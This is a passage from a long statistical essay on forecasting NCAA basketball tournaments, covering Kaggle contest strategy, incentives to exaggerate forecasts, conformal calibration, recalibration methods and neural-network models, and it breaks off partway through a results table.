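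Adding the women's tournament doubles the number of games each year to 126. Women's games also tend to be more lopsided, which reduces the noise. Beat Navy's best models averaged a Brier score of 0.187 on past men's tournaments and 0.134 on women's. Using the average, 0.160, in place of p(1 − p) in the formula gives about 1,030 games for a five-point gap. That is about eight years of both tournaments, compared with 19 years of the men's alone. This assumes the same forecaster is better by the same amount in both tournaments, which may be wrong if the men's and women's models use different data.

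Pooling seasons works only if forecasters keep the same methods, and few entrants leave a model unchanged for eight years. The alternative is to run fixed models on many more games. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated longer versions of a 64-match contest to see how the chance of winning changes for an entrant who knows the true probabilities. It notes that this is practical only for models, since people would find it a burden to make hundreds of forecasts. A college basketball season has roughly 6,000 men's games, so two models could forecast 1,250 of them in a few weeks. However, most of those games have a home team and many are mismatches, so the model that does better over a season may not do better in the NCAA tournament.

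Pleuss and Turner compared their old and new models on the same tournaments. On the men's tournaments from 2021 to 2025, the 2026 model had a Brier score of 0.1871 and the 2024 random forest 0.1941. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the difference in scores over those roughly 315 games is about 0.005, so the new model led by 1.4 standard errors. They had also chosen the new model after about 196 experiments scored on recent seasons, and the best result of many attempts is usually partly luck. When they retrained the old models on 2026 data, the 2024 random forest benefited from its more cautious forecasts in the first two rounds. They expected the new model to pull ahead in the later rounds, but only 15 games remained.

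## The 2017 winner: an entry designed to finish first

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 contest with an entry he designed to win prize money. Most entrants submit their best estimates of the probabilities. Landgraf also made such estimates, but then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, the places that paid.

### A model of the games and a model of the rivals

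Landgraf described his method in an interview with Kaggle after the contest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the interview as an example of strategic forecasting. He built one model of who would win each game and another of "what the competitors are likely to submit". Entries from earlier contests were available, and he trained the second model on those from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and his rivals' entries 10,000 times, producing a leaderboard each time.

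Kaggle allowed two entries, so the last step was to find the pair that reached the top five most often. A general-purpose optimiser was slow and gave poor results, which isn't surprising when each entry contains 2,278 probabilities. Landgraf instead drew many pairs of candidates from the game model's posterior, the range of probabilities that remain plausible given the data, and kept the most successful pair. Every candidate was therefore a reasonable set of forecasts, though not his single best estimate.

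Landgraf estimated that submitting the posterior mean, the average of all those plausible forecasts, would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that the optimised pair raised this to 25%. A random entry among 441 participants would have about a 1% chance, so most of his advantage came from the quality of his underlying forecasts.

The gain of ten percentage points also overstates the value of strategy, because it compares one honest entry with two optimised ones. Any sensible second entry would have produced some of that gain. Both figures assume that Landgraf's two models were right. He checked the model of rivals by comparing its simulated leaderboards with the real ones. It matched 2016 well, but in 2017 more entries had low losses than it predicted. In both years it accurately predicted the fifth-place score, which is the score an entry has to beat.

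Winning is only weak evidence that the strategy worked, because by Landgraf's own figures a top-five finish was 1.7 times as likely with the optimised pair as with the honest entry. For 2018 he put his chance of a prize at about 4%, according to Battelle, because Kaggle now paid only the top three. The field had also doubled.

### Why a prize changes the best forecast

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best average score when they report the probabilities they believe. But winning a prize depends on beating the other entrants, and an entrant who just misses the money gets the same as one who misses by a lot. An entrant trying to win a prize can therefore have reason to accept a worse average score for a better chance of a very good one.

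Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event, where the forecaster with the better score wins a prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

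In a tournament, the simplest gamble is to forecast 99% for one team in an even game. The table shows how moving that forecast from 50% to 99% changes the average score.

| Metric and number of games | Improvement if right | Damage if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, 63 games | 0.0108 | 0.0621 | 0.0256 |
| Brier score, 63 games | 0.0040 | 0.0116 | 0.0038 |
| Brier score, 126 games | 0.0020 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |

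Lopez and Matthews' two entries in 2014 had log losses of 0.5295, the winning score, and 0.5411. One correct gamble would have lowered the weaker entry's loss to 0.5302, almost level with the winning score. A wrong gamble would have raised the winning entry's loss to 0.592, worse than the median.

Under log loss, a wrong gamble hurts the score almost six times as much as a correct one improves it, but an entrant who cares only about prizes can ignore most of that harm. Even if a wrong gamble eliminates any chance of a prize, gambling improves the entrant's overall chance whenever a correct gamble would more than double it. A correct gamble is more likely to do that for an entrant just outside the prize places than for one who expects to win.

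Log loss also limits what gambling can achieve. An entry's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole set of results. So if the honest probabilities are correct, the chance that a given other entry beats them by a total of G is at most e^(−G). Making up the 2014 gap of 0.0116 per game requires a G of 0.73, so no strategy could close that gap more than 48% of the time. Gambling on a single even game comes close to this limit, improving the average log loss by 0.0108 half the time.

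*Double check your work (Kaggle Women's NCAA tournament 2019)* (2019), an entrant's blog post, describes a bolder attempt. The entrant gave Michigan, Michigan State and Buffalo each a 100% chance of winning in the first round, but put the chance of all three winning at about 10%. Three wins would have cut the total log loss by 2.3, or 0.037 per game, about the gap between first place and the median in the 2014 men's contest.

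Michigan and Buffalo won, but a coding error had left the gambles out of the file. After nine games the entrant ranked 294th of 505 with a log loss of 0.359, and calculated that the intended forecasts would have ranked 15th with 0.195. Gambles affect early leaderboards more because the log loss is averaged over fewer games. Over 63 games, the same two correct picks would have lowered the log loss by 0.023.

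### Covering both outcomes

A second entry can remove the risk of a gamble. Suppose an entrant submits two files that are identical except for one evenly matched first-round game, where one file gives the first team a 99% chance of winning and the other gives it 1%. If Kaggle ranks the entrant by the better file, the score improves by 0.0108 over a 50% forecast, whichever team wins.

An even game is the best one to cover. If one team is a 75% favourite, the better of the two entries improves on the honest forecast by 0.0044 when the favourite wins and 0.0218 when it loses, or 0.0088 on average. Two entries can't fully cover a second game as well, because two games have four possible combinations of results.

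An entrant can also use the two files for different goals. The 2019 entrant submitted one file of plain predictions and intended the other to contain the gambles. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, written by a 2016 entrant, similarly recommends using one entry to finish as high as possible on average and the other to try for the prizes, which that year ranged from $10,000 for first place to $1,000 for fifth.

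Landgraf's search over pairs was a more general version of this idea. If two entries do well in the same simulated tournaments, submitting both adds little, so the best pair isn't necessarily the two best single entries. Lopez and Matthews' pair in 2014 was a much milder hedge.

### Being different from the field

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate, moving forecasts towards 0 or 1. In their model, two forecasters predict one event, and each cares partly about the score and partly about beating the other. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident, and anyone who uses their forecasts has to correct for the exaggeration.

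With hundreds of entrants, exaggeration isn't always the best way to stand out. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble* simulated 700 tournaments with 900 entrants who all knew the true probabilities. In one version, each entrant exaggerated a little more than the one before. First place paid $10,000, and the entrant who didn't exaggerate won an average of $5,057, which implies finishing first about half the time. Everyone else had exaggerated in the same direction, so this entrant finished first whenever favourites did worse than expected.

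Another version added random noise to the forecasts instead, from none for the first entrant to a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for the last. The most accurate forecasts had the best average rank, but none of the first 88 entrants, whose noise had a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, won any money. Their forecasts were too alike to win, as were those of the best forecasters in Aldous's simulated contests.

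These results support Landgraf's decision to model his rivals, because whether a forecast stands out depends on what everyone else submits, and an entrant can't tell that from a model of basketball alone. The results also suggest some care in describing what he did. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) fairly notes that the 2017 winner admitted skewing his predictions. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, cite the interview as evidence that winners report more extreme probabilities. But Landgraf described choosing among plausible forecasts, which could have made his probability for a given game more or less extreme.

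Monroe and colleagues' new result is that the best forecaster may have the opposite incentive. Suppose the favourite has a 90% chance in each of 32 games, and the only rival forecaster says 50% every time. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster wins the contest if at least 23 favourites win. A forecaster who says 70% needs only 20, so is more likely to finish first despite a worse expected score.

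They use this example to show that the incentive to hedge remains however many events there are, contrary to the belief that honesty becomes the best policy when there are enough events. But the honest forecaster in the example already wins 99.9% of the time, so hedging gains almost nothing, and no Kaggle entrant has a lead like that. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is sufficiently unsure about the other's forecasts and the results. That condition is closer to a basketball contest, but the proof doesn't cover hundreds of contestants.

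They attribute the belief they are disputing to Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". In context, he meant only that honesty gives the best expected score, which is correct. Aldous's paper also says that contestants who care only about winning should not report truthfully.

### Lotteries that reward honesty

Organisers could remedy this by paying every entrant according to a proper score, but Witkowski and colleagues concede that one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay than hundreds of small ones. They also prove that no rule that picks a single winner without using chance can always make honest forecasting strictly better than the alternatives. A set of games has a limited number of possible results, while a forecast can take any value from 0 to 1, so some changes to a forecast never affect who wins.

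Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. It builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who paid each forecaster according to the difference between his or her score and the average of the others'. For one event and n forecasters, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − average R of the others)

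R is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. An entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with R, so the forecast with the best expected score also gives the best chance of winning the prize. When there are several events, the organisers average each entrant's chances across them and hold one draw.

In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% and says so now has a 50.5% chance of beating the rival who says 90%. If she says 95%, her chance falls to 49.4%. Exaggerating no longer helps her, but her chance of winning is close to even either way.

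The problem is much worse in a large field. With 441 entrants, an average entry would have a 0.227% chance of winning. An entry that beat the average Brier score by 0.02, a substantial lead, would have a 0.231% chance. Even a perfect entry would have at most a 0.45% chance (2/n, where n is the number of entrants). Under Kaggle's ordinary ranking, by contrast, an entry with the true probabilities won 12% to 16% of Lopez and Matthews' simulated contests.

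Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins the prize, but 63 games are far too few for 441 entrants. Two or three lottery wins would usually be enough for the prize, and the entrant with the 0.02 lead would be only about 5% more likely to win it than an average entrant.

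This version also guarantees honesty only if entrants believe that the result of one event tells them nothing about the others. A knockout tournament doesn't fit that condition well, because entrants can learn from early results about teams that play again. Neither lottery can use log loss, because the formula needs a score with a worst possible value and log loss has none. Kaggle's switch to the Brier score removed that obstacle.

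If everyone forecasts honestly, ordinary ranking needs far fewer events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gives a number proportional to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of entrants and ε is the shortfall in accuracy the organisers will accept. Going from 441 entrants to 3,485 raises the number of events by only a third. The paper suggests that relatively small changes to contest rules could help elicit honest forecasts without losing as much accuracy.

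As a remedy, Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed joint scoring rules, which change what forecasters compete for and give them a reason to cooperate. These rules may suit a company's own forecasters better than a public contest among strangers.

Organisers may not need to worry about exaggeration. In a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others, a simple average of strategic forecasts was, under certain assumptions, more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite this result but reply that better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports, and that strategic entrants spend time predicting their rivals that they could have spent predicting the games.

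### How common gambling is

Many entrants have little reason to gamble because only a few can win money. In the 2016 simulations, adding noise always hurt entrants who wanted a respectable rank. *My submission for March Machine Learning Mania 2025* (Wieland, 2025) describes an entry based only on each team's pace and efficiency. Wieland had planned to combine it with a fancier model but ran out of time, and published the method as a reference for others. LaRock also trusted a model's output in 2026.

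There seems to be no published count of how many entrants gamble. Arfa and Femiano claimed that the top and bottom teams in 2015 made adjustments by hand, but they gave no figures. Even if they were right, most entrants may not have done the same. Gambles push entries towards both ends of the leaderboard, so gamblers will be overrepresented among the winners even if they are rare in the field. Researchers with access to the submission files could look for isolated forecasts near 0 or 1 that don't fit the rest of an entry.

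Kaggle's rule changes have had mixed effects on the incentive to gamble. Paying three places instead of five in 2018 made an unusually good score more important. The switch to the Brier score in 2023 is often less of a deterrent than it appears, because it made gambling safer relative to the differences between entries. Two equally good entries whose forecasts differ by ten percentage points in a typical game usually finish about 0.029 apart in log loss over 63 games, or 0.011 apart in Brier score. A correct gamble on an even game improves an entry's score by a little over a third of that gap under either metric. A wrong one worsens it by about twice the gap under log loss, but only by about the same as the gap under the Brier score.

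Scoring the men's and women's games together, however, makes gambling on a game less effective, because each game counts for half as much. The typical gap between two such entries also shrinks, but only to about 0.007, so a correct gamble is worth 28% of that gap instead of 36%. At least one entrant still gambled after the change. *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023* describes manual overrides "to polarize" a model's predictions in an entry that scored 0.188.

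The limit on entries probably matters more. Entrants in 2019 could submit two, but by 2026 only one counted, according to the *Kaggle Submission Guide* from qrytics. Entrants can still upload several files but have to select one before the games begin, so they can no longer use a second entry to cover the other result of an even game or to submit their honest probabilities as a backup.

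## Calibration measured across seven seasons of men's and women's games

A single tournament has too few games to show whether a forecaster's 70% favourites win 70% of the time. Johnstone and Nettleton (2022), in *Using Conformal Win Probability to Predict the Winners*, tested forecasts on postseason games from seven seasons, 2014–15 to 2020–21. They needed trustworthy probabilities for individual games to estimate who would have won the tournaments cancelled in 2020.

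The season counts in the published version, Johnstone and Nettleton (2023), add up to 3,488 men's games and 3,188 women's games for those years. Most are from the conference tournaments that precede the NCAA tournament, and only about 400 of the men's games are from the NCAA tournament itself. The results therefore apply more to college basketball in March than to the 63 games that Kaggle scores.

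### Three routes from past games to a probability

For each season, Johnstone and Nettleton fitted one strength per team to the margins of regular-season games, as in the least-squares ratings described earlier, but added a term for games with a home team. They kept each team's strength fixed through the postseason and compared three ways of getting a win probability.

One way to get win probabilities was to assume that the model's errors follow a normal curve, as when converting point spreads. Another was to skip margins and fit a logistic regression to wins and losses. This second method ignores the size of each win and has trouble with an undefeated team, because raising that team's estimated strength always improves the fit.

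The conformal method replaces the normal curve with the model's own past errors. Suppose a model has predicted nine games, and the actual margins differed from its predictions by −16, −11, −7, −4, −1, 3, 6, 9 and 21 points. It now predicts that a team will win by 5. The team loses if the error is below −5, as it was in three of the nine games. The method adds the new game to the list as a tenth case and counts it as half:

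chance of losing = (3 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 35%

The team therefore has a 65% chance of winning. A normal curve with the same spread gives 67%. The full method also refits the model with the new game included at a margin of zero, which shifts all the errors slightly.

The same ranking gives a probability for any other margin. For the Baylor women's home game against Oregon State in 2019–20, Johnstone and Nettleton put the chance of Baylor winning by more than five points at 85%.

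The method works for any distribution of errors, but it assumes that the new game's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors. That is only approximately true here, because the past errors come from the regular season, when most games have a home team and many are mismatches.

### Results for men and women

The table shows each method's log loss divided by the best method's. The twelve-season figures are from the published version, which covers 2011–12 to 2022–23.

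| | Games | Conformal | Normal errors | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, seven seasons | 3,188 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Men, seven seasons | 3,488 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Women, twelve seasons | 5,313 | 1.000 | 1.016 | 1.023 |
| Men, twelve seasons | 6,121 | 1.000 | 1.026 | 1.033 |

The conformal method had the lowest log loss in six of the seven women's seasons and six of the seven men's. If two methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so seven seasons of either group alone aren't enough to show that the conformal method is better. Across both groups, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. In the longer study, the conformal method lost only one of 24 comparisons, so it won at least 11 of 12 seasons for both men and women. That would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

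The conformal method's advantage is real, but its size is puzzling. Johnstone and Nettleton note that the conformal and normal methods start from identical predicted margins. If the conformal probabilities were right, the normal ones would have to be off by around seven percentage points in a typical game for the normal method to do 2.6% worse. In the invented example above, which had nine errors, the two methods' probabilities differed by only two points.

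The conformal method also picked the winner in 71.3% of men's games, compared with 69.9% for the normal-curve method, a difference of about 86 games. Two methods with the same predicted margins should pick the same winner nearly every time, unless the errors are badly lopsided. Some of the gap may therefore come from another difference in the calculations, such as the treatment of neutral courts, rather than from dropping the normal curve.

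Direct measurements of calibration are less conclusive. Johnstone and Nettleton (2021), in *Which Teams Would Have Won the 2020 NCAA Men's and Women's Basketball Tournaments?*, a set of slides, give the expected calibration error (ECE) for each of the six seasons to 2019–20. These are the averages:

| | Conformal | Normal errors | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.085 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Men | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.084 |

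The conformal method had the lowest error in five of the six women's seasons and four of the six men's. But even perfectly calibrated forecasts have a nonzero ECE in a finite sample. In a season of 545 games, it would be about 0.04 with ten bins and 0.085 with forty. The slides don't give the number of bins, but the reliability plot in the later paper has forty. If the ECE was also computed with forty, none of the men's averages shows miscalibration.

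The slides also report the largest gap in any one bin, which is even less informative. For the conformal method in the 2014–15 men's season, it was 0.92. A gap that large almost certainly comes from a bin with only one or two games, such as one containing a single win by a team given an 8% chance.

### Good calibration without a good rank

Johnstone and Nettleton compared their conformal forecasts with Kaggle's men's leaderboards. The forecasts would have ranked at the 19th percentile in 2018 and the 82nd in 2019 (higher is better), with a median of 49th over seven contests. A model that uses only final scores and which team was at home can be well calibrated, but it isn't especially good at distinguishing strong teams from weak ones.

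They then applied the conformal step to three models that had finished first or second in a Kaggle contest. The averages below cover tournaments from 2015 to 2023, except that the random forest has no result for 2023.

| Model | Original log loss | With conformal step | Years improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 women's winner (XGBoost), women's games | 0.445 | 0.445 | 5 of 8 |
| The same model, men's games | 0.591 | 0.574 | 5 of 8 |
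| 2019 men's runner-up (logistic regression) | 0.577 | 0.571 | 5 of 8 |
| Beat Navy's 2021 random forest, men's games | 0.587 | 0.565 | 4 of 7 |

The step helped in 19 of 31 cases, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. It improved every model in 2018 and worsened every model in 2019, when the original models had some of their best scores. This suggests that the step mostly made the forecasts more cautious, which helps in years with many upsets. The step also changed more than calibration, because Johnstone and Nettleton had to rebuild the logistic regression to predict margins.

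### From single games to a title

A team's chance of winning the tournament follows from the game probabilities one round at a time:

chance of winning round j = chance of winning round j − 1 × Σ (chance of beating an opponent × chance that this opponent gets there)

The sum covers every team that could be the opponent in round j. In an eight-team example from Johnstone and Nettleton's slides, the top team has a 99% chance of beating team 8. It would then meet team 4 (65% likely), which it beats 86% of the time, or team 5 (35% likely), which it beats 92% of the time. Its chance of reaching the final is 0.99 × (0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.92) = 87%. The same calculation for the final gives it about a 60% chance of winning the title.

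Johnstone and Nettleton gave Kansas about a 26% chance of winning the cancelled 2020 men's tournament. In the women's tournament, they gave Baylor 29%, South Carolina 28% and Oregon 21%. Baylor's chance was 30% under one published bracket projection and 22% under another that put Connecticut in its region.

The data mattered far more than the choice between a normal curve and a conformal ranking. In the 2021 slides, Connecticut was the women's favourite at 29% and Baylor had only 4%. A year later Connecticut had 7%, a larger change than the choice of method could have produced. The early figures were probably wrong because of errors in the records, since the slides mention inconsistent team names and difficulty getting women's results, and the 2022 version used audited data.

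However, small errors compound over several rounds. Suppose a strong team's true chances in the six rounds are 98%, 88%, 80%, 72%, 65% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 19% chance of the title. An overconfident model that multiplies the log-odds by 1.2 would give 99%, 92%, 84%, 76%, 68% and 62%. Each is off by about four points at most, but the title chance becomes 24%, a quarter too high.

Even perfectly calibrated game forecasts can give the wrong chance of winning the title. If a team is equally likely to be a good one that wins 70% of its games or a great one that wins 90%, then 80% is the right forecast for its first game. Its chance of winning six games in a row is the average of 0.7⁶ and 0.9⁶, or 32%. Using 80% for every game gives only 26%, because it ignores that a team that keeps winning is probably the great one. Silver Bulletin raises a team's rating after each simulated win,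 which is one way to deal with this.

These errors matter more in bracket pools, where picking the champion earns many points, than on Kaggle, which scores only individual games. Decary and colleagues found that their estimates of an entry's chances in a pool changed significantly depending on which source of win probabilities they used.

### Repairing a miscalibrated model

If a model's probabilities are consistently too extreme or too close to 50%, a forecaster can adjust them without changing the model. The usual methods differ in how flexible their adjustments can be.

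Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that takes the model's output as its only input:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Setting *a* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and *b* shifts them all in one direction. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found that Platt scaling did poorly in simulations when the input was the raw probability, and that using log-odds instead largely fixed the problem.

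Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single parameter, T. It is the natural form of Platt scaling for neutral-court games, where the constant b should be zero.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability should never fall as the original forecast rises. It fits a step function to the results by merging neighbouring forecasts into groups until the win rate rises from each group to the next. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) says it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the forecasts, but is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. Platt scaling suits the S-shaped distortions typical of boosted trees and support vector machines.

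Shrinking moves every forecast a fixed fraction of the way to 50%, and clipping moves only the forecasts beyond a limit back to that limit. Neither needs fitting if the forecaster picks the fraction or limit in advance.

| Original forecast | Temperature 1.25 | Shrunk by a tenth | Clipped at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 95% |

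Temperature scaling mostly changes forecasts in the middle of the range and barely moves those for near-certain favourites. Shrinking changes the near-certain forecasts most, so it is a poor choice for a model whose 99% forecasts are right. Clipping limits the log loss from an upset. Capping 1 seeds at 95% against 16 seeds, when they really win 98.8% of the time, adds about 0.0014 to the expected average log loss over 63 games, but it reduces the loss on an upset from 4.4 to 3.0. Clipping has little benefit under the Brier score.

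The best recalibration method depends on how the model is miscalibrated. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared methods on models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five models. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst-calibrated models but slightly harmed those that were already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed where the training method had pushed forecasts into two separate clusters.

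Some sports models need no recalibration. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) tested a model of Italian soccer and found a best-fitting temperature of 0.99, where 1 means no change. The betting market's forecasts were about as well calibrated as the model's but scored better because they were sharper, so adjusting the model's probabilities could not have closed the gap.

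Much of the miscalibration that newer work finds in sport is in forecasts near certainty. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) examined published in-game win probabilities for professional basketball and American football, and found the clearest errors late in games and at forecasts close to 0 or 1. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that prices on sports prediction markets became not extreme enough just before contracts expired, with teams priced near 100% winning more often than their prices implied. Neither finding applies directly to forecasts made days before a game.

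### Why a few hundred games can mislead

Recalibrating forecasts means fitting another model, which can overfit. Five men's tournaments provide 315 games. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster fits temperature scaling to them, the multiplier on the log-odds should be 1, but its standard error is about 0.13, so the adjustment could easily turn a correct 90% into 87% or 92%.

Fitting one unnecessary parameter to N games increases log loss by roughly 1/(2N) per game on average, which is 0.0016 for 315 games. If a model's log-odds are 5% too large, a perfect correction would reduce log loss by only about 0.0003, so fitting a correction makes the forecasts worse on average. If they are 20% too large, the reduction is about 0.004, and fitting a correction improves the forecasts on average. The two effects balance when the true distortion equals the standard error, about 13%, and few serious entrants'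 models are likely to be that far off. Pleuss and Turner found that recalibration made their 2026 model worse.

Isotonic regression is riskier because it estimates many steps. If the 20 strongest favourites in the training games all won, the top step is 100%, and one later upset produces an infinite log loss. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared isotonic regression with a two-parameter curve at this scale, using 200 training cases. The two had almost the same average error, but the isotonic results varied more than twice as much from one sample to another.

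It is easy to mistake noise in a reliability diagram for miscalibration and correct it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a calibration curve fitted to 178 resolved prediction markets. The largest gap was for contracts priced at about 25%, of which only 12% paid out. With 33 contracts in the bin, that gap is 1.7 standard errors, and chance could easily produce one that large in at least one of ten bins.

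Recalibration is more reliable with far more data. *Structural pressure networks and the collective resolution of high-pressing sequences in football* (2026) fitted its adjustments to hundreds of thousands of moments when a soccer team began to press its opponents. On matches not used for fitting, the calibration slope, which should be 1, went from 0.912 to 1.005. College basketball doesn't have that much data from March, but a regular season has several thousand games. The conformal method takes its errors from those games, which is an advantage over any correction fitted to past tournaments, provided regular-season errors resemble tournament errors.

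### Choosing a model by calibration or by accuracy

Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, compared choosing models by calibration with choosing them by accuracy, the share of winners picked. They trained models on several seasons of professional (NBA) basketball, then simulated bets on one further season at published odds. Models chosen for calibration returned +34.69% on average and +36.93% in the best case, while models chosen for accuracy returned −35.17% on average and +5.56% in the best case.

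The gap between the two returns is 69.86 percentage points. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) restates it as returns "69.86% higher", which makes no sense when one of them is negative.

Walsh and Joshi concluded that calibration is the more important metric for any decision based on probabilities. One season of betting is weak evidence for that. Random bets at standard odds would lose about 5% on average, so average returns of +35% and −35% probably depend heavily on how the simulation sized its bets. Accuracy was also a weak alternative to compare with calibration, because Zimmermann's *Wages of wins* (2017) had already shown, using bets that included the college postseason, that picking more winners doesn't necessarily earn more. Comparing calibration with a proper score such as log loss would have been a harder test, because proper scores reward discrimination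 as well as calibration.

Forecasts of the 2026 soccer World Cup show that calibration and a proper score can rank models differently. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the AI model with the lowest calibration error on its top picks, 0.068, had the worst Brier score of the four tested. With only 104 matches, neither ranking is very reliable.

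Later work on betting suggests that neither calibration nor accuracy determines profit, because a bettor makes money only where the forecast differs from the price. Hubacek (2024), in a doctoral thesis, built an NBA model to be less correlated with the market and found that it could profit despite worse conventional scores. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give the example of a team that the market prices at 50% and a forecaster puts at 90%, when the true probability is 60%. The forecaster is much less accurate than the market, but buying the team at 50 cents still earns 10 cents on average.

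Calibration matters again when the bettor decides how much to stake. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth if the forecast is right, this forecaster would bet 80% of the bankroll, when the correct amount is 20%. At 80%, the bankroll would shrink by about a quarter per bet in the long run, even though every bet has a positive expected return. Gu and colleagues tested staking rules on 94,453 AI forecasts and found Kelly highly sensitive to miscalibrated probabilities. For the stronger models, the only rule that reliably made money in simulation was to stake in proportion to the difference between forecast and price.

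A good calibration score across all games doesn't protect a bettor either, because the games a bettor chooses aren't a random sample. *JockeyBench* (2026), a test of AI models on horse racing, found that seven of nine models were too cautious about their top picks overall when they chose bets directly. On the picks that the Kelly rule selected, all nine were overconfident. One gave those horses an average chance of 16.8%, but 5.2% of them won. The rule selects horses whose forecast is well above the market's, and a forecast can be that high because it uses information missing from the market's or because it is wrong.

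## A 2025 comparison of two kinds of neural network

Johnstone and Nettleton calibrated their forecasts after predicting each game's margin, whereas Md Imtiaz Habib tried to get calibrated forecasts from the training itself. In *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (August 2025), Habib trained each of two kinds of neural network twice on Kaggle's data, once to minimize log loss and once to minimize the Brier score. Habib concluded that one combination of network and training goal was best at telling winners from losers and another gave the most trustworthy probabilities, but the differences are too small to support that conclusion. Habib also reports no score for a simpler model, so we can't tell whether the neural networks' added complexity improved the forecasts.

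### How the networks work

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and feeds the results into another layer of sums. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on past games. Deep learning means using networks with several layers.

Habib's main inputs are seeds, Elo ratings and "team quality", an estimate of each team's strength fitted to the season's point margins. The other inputs are whether the game is men's or women's and, for men's games only, the coach's past win rate. Each game appears twice in the data, with the teams in opposite orders, so training can't bias the network toward the team listed first.

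One of the two networks is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. Rios, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Sequence LSTM Modeling for NBA Game Outcome Prediction*, give the standard update, which for a single memory cell is:

new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate

output = o × tanh(new memory)

The candidate is new information from the current item. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the cell keeps, adds and passes on. The network computes all of them from the current item and its previous output. Suppose a cell holds 0.8, f is 0.9, i is 0.4 and the candidate is −0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.52. An LSTM that read a team's season game by game could learn to keep evidence of long-run strength while gradually forgetting one bad game.

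The other network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which compares all the items in a sequence at once. For each item it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The better one item's query matches another's key, the more weight the other's value gets in the first item's new description:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, two items with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 73% and 27%.

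Both designs are meant for long sequences, but Habib's input has only two rows, each summarizing one team's season, so neither network receives a series of games. The LSTM processes one row and then the other. Habib suggests that this "progression" from one team to the other may have helped the LSTM's calibration, but the order of the teams is arbitrary and no time passes between the rows. Habib acknowledges that the inputs can't reflect recent form and proposes adding "recurrent memory modules" in future work. An LSTM is already such a module, but it would need game-by-game data to track recent form.

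With the two-row format, the two teams' chances may not add up to 100%, as they always do in logistic regression without a constant. An LSTM might give one team a 70% chance in one order and its opponent a 35% chance in the other. Training on both orders encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Averaging the two estimates of each team's chance would fix this, but Habib doesn't report doing so.

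The networks also have many weights for the amount of data available. With five inputs per team, Habib's LSTM would have about 5,400 weights, while a logistic regression on seed, Elo and quality differences has three. The logistic regression in *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, which uses the same family of Kaggle files, had 2,410 tournament games to train on. Entering each game twice doesn't add new results.

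### Four sets of scores

The table gives Habib's results. Expected calibration error (ECE) has two columns because Habib reports it in two tables with different numbers and does not explain the difference.

| Network | Trained on | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE, one table | ECE, the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Log loss | 73.31% | 0.8317 | 0.1617 | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| LSTM | Brier score | 72.80% | 0.8274 | 0.1589 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
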